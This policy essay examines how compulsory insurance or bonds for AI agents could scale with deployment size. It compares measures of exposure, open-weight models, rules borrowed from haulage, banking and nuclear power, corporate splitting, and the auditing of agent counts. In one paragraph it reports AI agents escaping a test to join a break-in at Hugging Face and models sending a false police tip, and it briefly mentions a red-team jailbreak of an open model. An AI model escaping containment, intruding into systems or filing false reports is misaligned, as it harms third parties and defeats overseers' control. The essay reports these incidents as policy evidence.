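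The amount of cover could shrink as developers ran more agents. If twice as many agents doubled the expected yearly loss to 4%, investors would want 20% to 28% a year at the same multiples of expected loss, and the same $50 million would support only about $180 million to $250 million. To double their original cover, the developers would have to pay four times as much. A rule that fixed what developers spend on bonds would therefore produce less cover as the risk rose, so a rule would have to set the amount of cover instead.

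If the bond pays only after a court awards damages, victims may wait years. Tying the payout to a measurable event, such as an AI system seizing more than a set amount of computing power, would be faster, but someone would have to choose an event that reliably signals a disaster. The bond could instead pay when AI losses across the whole industry pass a set total. This would suit a flaw that causes a million small losses, because nobody would need to decide how many incidents there had been. But it would make all developers share the cost of one developer's carelessness. To counter this, AI Frontiers would make each developer's payments depend on an independent safety score.

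*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* identifies a suitable trigger measure as the main thing missing. Investors may also hesitate because an AI disaster would probably push down technology shares, so they could lose on the bond and on their other investments together, which rarely happens with hurricanes. Some investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares, but that would make the cover more expensive.

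### What should the sum depend on?

These schemes measure exposure in several ways, and the measures respond very differently when a deployment grows. The table shows how six of them change when a developer runs ten times as many copies of the same agent, and when it runs the same number but raises each agent's spending limit tenfold.

| Exposure measure | Ten times as many copies | Spending limits ten times higher |
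|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | No change | No change |
| Revenue | Rises, but less than tenfold if prices fall | Little or no change |
| Users | No change if existing customers run the copies | No change |
| Agents | Tenfold | No change |
| Actions | About tenfold | No change |
| Money the agents can move | Tenfold | Tenfold |

Weil and Friedman both include computing power in their proposals, and the FRONTIER Act uses the amount used in training to decide which models it covers. Training a model takes the same computing power whether the developer then runs one copy or a million. Training compute is therefore a rough guide to how much harm each copy could do, as a reactor's power is for each reactor, and it needs to be combined with a count of copies. Thresholds based on it also go out of date. Friedman warns that new designs may reach dangerous abilities with smaller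 models. That would be a reason to lower a size threshold, but the FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its thresholds and not lower them.

The computing power used to run agents would be a better guide to the size of a deployment. Cloud companies bill for it, so a regulator could often check a developer's figure against those bills. But a developer that made its agents use less computing power would owe less cover for the same work, so the regulator would often have to revise the cover required per unit of computing power.

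Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of how much damage it could cause. A developer that gave its agents away to gain customers would have many agents in use and almost no revenue from them. The number of users can also understate the potential damage, since one customer can run ten thousand agents.

Counting agents or actions tracks risk more closely, but both counts depend on how the rule defines an agent or an action. A developer could merge ten agents into one that does ten jobs, or record a long series of transfers as one action. A $5 refund and a $5 million payment would also count the same, unless the rule weights each action by the money involved.

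Measuring a deployment by its agents' permissions avoids most of the problems with counting agents. If a rule measures how much money a developer's agents can move before anyone stops them, merging ten agents into one doesn't change the total, because the new agent has the combined limit. The rule would need separate rates for permissions that involve no money, such as deleting files or sending messages, and a regulator would have to estimate those rates with little data on past losses.

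The serious gap is harm that agents do without permission. According to 葉, about 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. They were escaping from a test, so they had no customers, earned no revenue and had no permission to enter Hugging Face's systems. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the police during testing. A measure that counted only released agents would have missed both incidents.

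A sum based on permissions would therefore need a second part, based on tests of what the models could do if they exceeded those permissions. It should also count the agents a developer runs internally, because a developer can run thousands of them before it has any customers.

### Models that anyone can copy

A developer can no longer measure how much a model is used once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then run the model on their own computers and remove its safety limits. The developer cannot count these copies, update them or switch them off. The number of downloads is a poor measure of use, because one download can lead to a single copy or a million.

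Weil would treat the release of a model's weights as a reason for the insurer to set new terms, and the FRONTIER Act lists it among the changes that can require a new risk assessment. But yearly insurance is a poor fit for a model whose weights have been released. People could still be using a model released in 2027 to do harm in 2032, when its developer might have stopped buying insurance or gone out of business. A rule could require the developer to set aside a single sum at release, based on what the model can do without its safeguards, and keep it available for a set number of years.

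The regulator would have to choose that sum without a natural upper limit. The worst case for a hosted model can be based on how much the agents could do before the developer shut them down, but the developer of a published model can never shut down the agents that run on it, so the calculation has no cutoff point.

A large financial requirement could also work as a ban, particularly for a developer that earns nothing from its model. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models, arguing that these models strengthen defences and make AI more transparent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, doubts that argument. Whether to require a sum large enough to prevent release probably depends on what the model can do. It might be right for a model that could help someone attack a power grid, and pointless for one that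 can only summarise documents.

The companies that run open models could carry much of the duty instead. A business running 100,000 agents on an open model can count them as easily as one that rents its model from OpenAI. Placing the duty on these companies would also help with foreign developers, which may have no American assets for a court to seize. The British security company Mindgard got Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, to produce dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American insurance rule would be hard to enforce against Moonshot, but it could apply to any American company that used the model.

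Small businesses might then carry the cost of faults they did not cause. According to a summary of the model bill by the Future of Life Institute (2026), developers already use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or repair the underlying model. A rule that applied only above a certain number of agents could limit this. Victims of a criminal who runs a model at home would still have no cover, and their only source of money is probably an industry fund like the one for oil spills from untraceable ships.

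### Cost, capacity and extreme risks

Compulsory insurance could keep new companies out of the market. Weil replies that an industry that raises tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums proportional to its risks, and that a developer that cannot afford them should slow down or change what it does. Trout adds in a 2024 paper that a mandate can lower the average premium, because safe companies cannot drop out and leave insurers with only the risky ones. Both replies are more convincing for frontier developers than for a small company that runs agents on somebody else's model. A requirement that starts low and rises with exposure would suit the small company better than a single high minimum.

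The objection that insurers do not have enough money is harder to answer. The largest policies now on sale for AI agents pay about $50 million. At the prices AI Frontiers expects for catastrophe bonds, $10 billion of cover would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year, if enough investors wanted to provide it. Weil accepts this limit and would require cover only for harms that private money can pay for.

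The required sum would then depend on how much cover insurers can sell. A developer whose fleet grew tenfold might not have to hold any more cover, because no insurer would sell it more. A rule could instead keep raising the sum with exposure and let developers meet whatever insurers won't cover with reserves that their other creditors could not touch. These reserves would cost start-ups much more than they would cost rich developers, but rich developers would also usually have larger fleets.

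Sceptics also doubt that anyone can price an extreme AI disaster. Weil points out that insurers covered satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. They need only a price at which they are willing to offer cover, and can charge more when they are unsure. This works up to the policy limit, but an insurer with $1 billion at stake loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $1 trillion one, so its premium will not reflect the difference. Weil concedes this, and would make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

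For the largest risks, Weil also proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose a careless practice is 100 times as likely to cause a near miss as a $1 trillion catastrophe. Damages of $10 billion for each near miss would make the developer face the full expected cost of the catastrophe while it still had the money to pay. A developer that ran more agents would probably have more near misses, so its total damages would rise with the size of the deployment without a formula linking the two. But a court would have to estimate how close the developer had come to disaster, and a developer facing a $10 billion penalty would have a strong reason to hide its near misses.

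## The same AI deployment under each rule: a worked comparison

A regulator that didn't want to wait for a new law on AI insurance could copy a rule from another field. For a company running a million agents, the required sum would range from $1 million to about €5 billion, depending on the rule. For comparison, the company in the first section's example expects its agents to cause 100 losses of $1 million each in an average year. By the correlation formula, it needs $126 million if the agents fail independently and $2.68 billion if the correlation between their failures is 0.01.

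The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1071/2009* (2009) sets one of the simplest per-unit rules, for road hauliers. A haulier must have capital and reserves of €9,000 for its first vehicle, €5,000 for each further vehicle over 3.5 tonnes and €900 for each further van of 2.5 to 3.5 tonnes. It normally proves this with audited yearly accounts, although the authorities can accept a bank guarantee or insurance instead. The rule exists to keep hauliers able to pay their ordinary debts, not to compensate accident victims, so there is no particular reason to think €5,000 is the right amount for an AI agent. But it illustrates a requirement that rises by a fixed amount per unit, with no maximum.

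### Seven rules and two fleets

The table applies seven rules to the million agents and to a fleet of 10,000.

| Rule and its field | Assumption | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum (self-driving cars) | The company has one permit | $5 million | $5 million |
| Stepped sum (fuel tanks) | Each agent is a tank, and one policy covers them all | $2 million | $2 million |
| Largest single unit (oil tankers) | Each agent is a ship with a $1 million cap | $1 million | $1 million |
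| Sum per unit (road haulage) | Each agent is a heavy truck | €50 million | €5 billion |
| A tenth of a year's flow (customs) | Each agent handles $2,000 of payments a year, which stand in for duties | $2 million | $200 million |
| Rising share of income (banks) | Each agent adds €10,000 to the business indicator | €12 million | €1.47 billion |
| Shared pool (nuclear reactors) | Five developers each owe what one large reactor owes, on top of $500 million of insurance | $1.29 billion | $1.29 billion |

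The next table compares each sum with what the fleet needs, counting a euro as a dollar. Anything below 100% is too little.

| Rule | 10,000 agents, independent | 10,000 agents, correlated | 1,000,000 agents, independent | 1,000,000 agents, correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | 140% | 19% | 4% | 0.2% |
| Stepped sum | 56% | 7% | 2% | 0.07% |
| Largest single unit | 28% | 4% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
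| Sum per unit | 14 times | 186% | 40 times | 187% |
| A tenth of a year's flow | 56% | 7% | 159% | 7% |
| Rising share of income | 335% | 45% | 12 times | 55% |
| Shared pool | 360 times | 48 times | 10 times | 48% |

The first three rules fail for the large fleet because none would cover more than 5% of the company's losses, even in an average year. A fixed sum can still look sensible while a technology is new and fleets are small.

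The haulage rule requires nearly twice what correlated agents need at both sizes. A regulator could correct that by cutting the rate to about €2,700 per agent. But if the agents were independent, the original rate would make the larger company hold 40 times too much. A regulator can't tell which of these mistakes it is making without an estimate of the correlation.

The customs result depends almost entirely on the assumed $2,000 of payments per agent. If each agent handled $500,000, as in the first section's table of possible rules, 10% of the payments would be $50 billion. Customs officials can use 10% because the full amount of the duties is owed, whereas only a small part of the money an agent handles is likely to go missing. At $500,000 per agent, a rate of about 0.5% would produce the amount required for the correlated agents.

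The bank formula covers about half of the correlated need at both sizes, but this result also depends on an assumption, namely that each agent adds €10,000 to the indicator.

The shared pool depends on the number of developers, so it is the same size for either fleet. It would also pay out slowly, because reactor owners owe at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor. On the same terms, the insurance and the pool payments from five developers could together provide $624 million in the first year.

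If the once-a-century flaw from the first section surfaced and caused $10 billion in losses, the haulage rule would cover half. Each of the other rules would cover less than 15%.

### Why the sums differ so much

The next table compares the rules themselves, including four that the worked example leaves out.

| Field | What the rule counts | How the sum grows | Upper limit | Joint failure | When the count changes |
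|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving cars | Nothing | Not at all | $5 million per permit | Ignored | Never |
| Road haulage | Vehicles, by weight | In proportion | None | Ignored | Yearly |
| Data breaches | People and sales | In steps, slower than the count | 1 billion won | Ignored | Yearly |
| Fuel tanks | Tanks | One step | $2 million a year per policy | Ignored | Policy anniversary |
| Texas oil wells | Wells | Three tiers | $250,000 | Ignored | Yearly licence renewal |
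| Oil tankers | Tonnage of the largest ship | With the ship, not the fleet | None per ship | One ship at a time | When the largest ship changes |
| Offshore wells | Worst possible spill | In steps | $150 million | Ignored | With the spill plan |
| Large reactors | Reactors in the industry | In proportion to the industry | $16.3 billion per accident | The same owners pay for every accident | When a reactor joins or leaves |
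| Banks | Income | Slightly faster than size | None | Higher rates for large banks | Yearly, over a three-year average |
| Clearing houses | Members' positions | In proportion | None | The two largest losses at once | Daily |
| Customs | Duties | In proportion | None | Ignored | Monthly |

The rules for hauliers, banks, clearing houses and importers set no upper limit on how much a firm must hold or post. This money is mostly the firm's own capital, or security for what it owes in the ordinary course of business. Rules that depend more on outside cover for accidents tend to cap the requirement at a fixed amount.

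Only the clearing houses' rule assumes that separate firms will fail on the same day. The haulage rule still provides enough money for such a joint failure in the worked example, because its rate is high.

### Splitting the fleet among small companies

All these figures are for a single company running the agents. If it divided them equally among 100 subsidiaries, the total required would rise from $5 million to $500 million under the flat rule and from $2 million to $200 million under the fuel tank rule. Under the haulage rule, the total would rise by only €396,000, because each subsidiary would have one vehicle at the higher first rate. The total would fall only under the bank formula, from €1.47 billion to €1.2 billion.

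Most of these rules therefore give a company no reason to split into subsidiaries. But a company may do so anyway, because someone harmed by one subsidiary's agents usually has no claim on the other 99 or on the parent.

New York taxi owners used this method in the 1950s, when the law required a bond or insurance for every cab, so total coverage rose in step with the fleet. *Teller v. Clear Service Co* (Street, 1958), a ruling in the case of a pedestrian hit by a taxi, describes a family that owned 300 cabs through 150 companies with two cabs each. The bonds could pay up to $3 million in total, but the bond for the cab that hit the pedestrian would pay any one person at most $5,000. The company's only other assets were its two cabs, worth $2,300 each, so she could hope to collect about $9,600. The family's taxi licences were worth about $5.1 million, but the law gave accident victims no way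 to claim them.

In 1937, 380 companies owned the city's fleet cabs, averaging 22 each. By 1958 there were 2,120 companies with about three each. Street thought that lower taxes on small companies explained some of the change, but that most owners mainly wanted to avoid paying accident victims. The splitting began around the time of a 1952 fare increase that made the licences more valuable, so the owners had more to protect. In a later case, Walkovszky v. Carlton, the company whose cab hit the plaintiff had two heavily mortgaged taxis and the minimum $10,000 of insurance. *Corporations—Stockholders' Personal Liability* reports that its main owners had nine other companies like it.

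A per-agent rule could go wrong in the same way. If each of a million agents had its own €5,000 bond, the bonds would total €5 billion, but the victim of a $1 million loss could claim only €5,000. In an average year, with 100 such losses, the bonds would pay about €500,000 towards $100 million of harm. A rule can use the number of agents to set the total bond, but the whole amount should be available for any claim.

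Some evidence suggests that firms in other industries have split up to avoid liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied dangers such as workplace exposures that cause disease many years later. A firm facing such claims has time to move the dangerous work into a small company with few assets. Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to examine how many small firms entered American industries between 1967 and 1980, when, they say, changes in liability law strengthened the incentive to do this. In hazardous industries, the number of new small firms grew noticeably faster than the general trend.

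The finding fits their explanation but doesn't prove it. Hansmann and Kraakman point out in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that the study doesn't report how many of the small firms were subsidiaries of larger ones. Stricter liability could also have raised prices and attracted independent newcomers. *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, which compares pollution across American states with different liability laws, suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes without necessarily growing in number.

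How companies limit their exposure to liability seems to vary by industry. Hansmann and Kraakman report that tobacco and hazardous waste companies mostly used subsidiaries, while chemical companies broke up or shrank. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Shell announced plans to have independent contractors carry its crude oil.

*Liability and organizational choice* argues that hiring a weak contractor can cost more in extra accidents than it saves. This risk would probably deter a developer whose name was on the agents more than one that customers had never heard of.

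Owners can also close a company before the claims arrive. Mason and Swanson (1996), in *Long-term Liability and the Choice of Liquidation*, model a firm that may cause a large harm in the future, and show that its owners sometimes do best by taking out the profits and shutting it down first. They also cite Roe's earlier view that this would be uncommon because of how modern companies are managed. For AI, early closure would matter most where an agent's mistakes go unnoticed for years. A bond could still cover those claims if it stayed in force for several years after the company closed.

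AI companies could split up more easily than taxi owners. Each taxi company at least owned two taxis, whereas an AI subsidiary could rent both its model and its computers and own almost nothing. Banking rules handle this problem well. Under the Basel Committee's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk*, a banking group calculates its capital from group-wide figures, which removes the saving from splitting. Calculations for a subsidiary use that subsidiary's own figures, which shows whether it has enough money of its own.

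A minimum sum for each company would also make subsidiaries with few assets expensive. Boomhower found that even modest bonds drove many small oil companies out of business in Texas. Hansmann and Kraakman would go further and make shareholders pay what a company cannot, in proportion to their shares. A parent that owned all of a subsidiary would then owe everything the subsidiary could not pay.

### Staying under the line and changing the count

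A company that can't split up may still be able to change what the regulator counts. The haulage rule requires €5,000 for an additional truck just over 3.5 tonnes but €900 for a van just under, so a haulier can lower its requirement by buying the van. Firms that use only vehicles of up to 2.5 tonnes are generally exempt.

A threshold based on an agent's settings is easier to avoid than one based on a truck's weight, because the settings are easier to change. Suppose a rule required $5,000 for each agent that could move more than $10,000 a day, and $900 for every other agent. A company with 1,000 agents that could each move $20,000 a day would need $5 million. If it replaced them with 2,000 agents limited to $10,000 each, it would need only $1.8 million, though the agents could still move $20 million a day in total. Rates that rise gradually, as in the bank formula, would remove the jump at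 $10,000, but the company would still need less if it divided the same total limit among more agents.

The choice between counting agents and counting calls (single requests to a model) creates an even larger gap. At $5,000 per agent, one agent making a million calls would need $5,000, while a million agents making one call each would need $5 billion, even if both did the same work. The single agent could also be more dangerous, because if it has a memory, one error stored there can affect all million calls.

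Counting calls would treat the two arrangements equally, but a company could then lower its count by putting 1,000 payments into a single call. Neither trick would work if the sum were based on the money the company's agents can move, as in the previous section.

### When a fleet doubles every month

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. By February 1 it reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook* (2026). Of the rules in the previous sections, only clearing-house margin could keep up with growth that fast.

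Even slower growth would be too fast for most of them. Suppose a company starts on January 1 with 10,000 agents, and the number doubles every month. It passes a million around July 20. The table shows how many agents a proportional rule would count on that day.

| How the rule counts | Agents counted | Share of the real fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Every day, like clearing houses | 977,000 | 98% |
| On the first of each month | 640,000 | 64% |
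| The past 12 months' activity, checked monthly, like customs | Equivalent to 76,000 | 8% |
| Once a year, in January | 10,000 | 1% |

The customs method does badly despite the monthly checks, because each check covers the whole previous year. A customs broker quoted by S&P Global (2025) says that when tariffs rise, importers must plan for a full 12 months at the current rates. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Continuous Bond Sufficiency Review and Bond Stacking Liability* (2018) likewise advises importers to forecast the year ahead and consider a bond above the minimum.

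For AI, a rule could make the forecast binding. A company that had shown cover for 100,000 agents could not run more until it showed cover for the larger number, so cover would come before growth however fast the fleet expanded. The company would pay for cover it didn't need if customers failed to appear, and it might have to turn customers away if they came sooner than expected. If it needed 50,000 extra agents for one weekend, it could buy a temporary bond, much as an importer can already buy a bond for a single shipment, as Foley & Lardner explain.

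The rates also need updating, which governments tend to do slowly. *Financial Responsibility*, an archived page on the fuel tank rule, gives the largest tank owners until January 1989 to show they could cover $1 million per leak and up to $2 million a year. The amounts on eCFR were the same in July 2026. New York's taxi bonds stayed at their 1932 level until at least 1958. Banking regulators are slow even with small corrections. In June 2025 the Basel Committee proposed clarifying how banks count rental income in the operational-risk formula, and the final version is set for implementation on April 1, 2029.

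A legislature could avoid some of this delay by putting the method in the law and letting a regulator set the rate per agent. Developers would object that the regulator could then double their costs without a vote. A limit on annual rate increases would reassure them, but it would also stop the regulator from responding fully to a much more dangerous model.

### Who checks the number

The security firm Wiz found that only about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million accounts, and that the network had no checks to tell AI agents from simple scripts, according to Fortune (2026). Wiz researcher Gal Nagli said he had told his own agent to register a million users, according to a later Fortune article (2026). A bond of €5,000 per registered agent would have come to €7.5 billion for the whole network, compared with about €85 million if the same amount were charged per owner.

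Moltbook's high agent count attracted attention. A company that needed cover for every agent would prefer a low count, and without outside checks it could leave agents out as easily as Nagli added them.

Clearing houses and customs officials can quickly update the sums they require, partly because a clearing house has a record of every contract it guarantees and customs receives a declaration for every shipment, so neither has to wait for a firm's yearly report. Model providers keep similar records of their customers' requests, but nobody outside a frontier developer automatically sees how many agents the developer runs for itself.

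For agents that customers pay for, an auditor could check the number reported to the regulator against the developer's invoices. The developer wants to be paid for all the work its agents do, so the invoices are unlikely to be too low. Internal agents have no invoices, so the auditor would have to rely on records of computing power, which show how much work the machines did but not how many agents did it or what those agents could access.

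Banking rules also make poor records costly. A bank with a €10 billion indicator and no operational losses would normally need about €800 million of capital, because its clean record reduces the requirement. If its loss data don't meet the Basel Committee's standards, it must hold at least the full €1.47 billion. Its supervisor can require more, and the bank must disclose publicly that it excluded the data. An AI rule could similarly assume that a company without reliable logs was running as many agents as its computers could support. That would give the company a strong reason to keep a count that an auditor could check.
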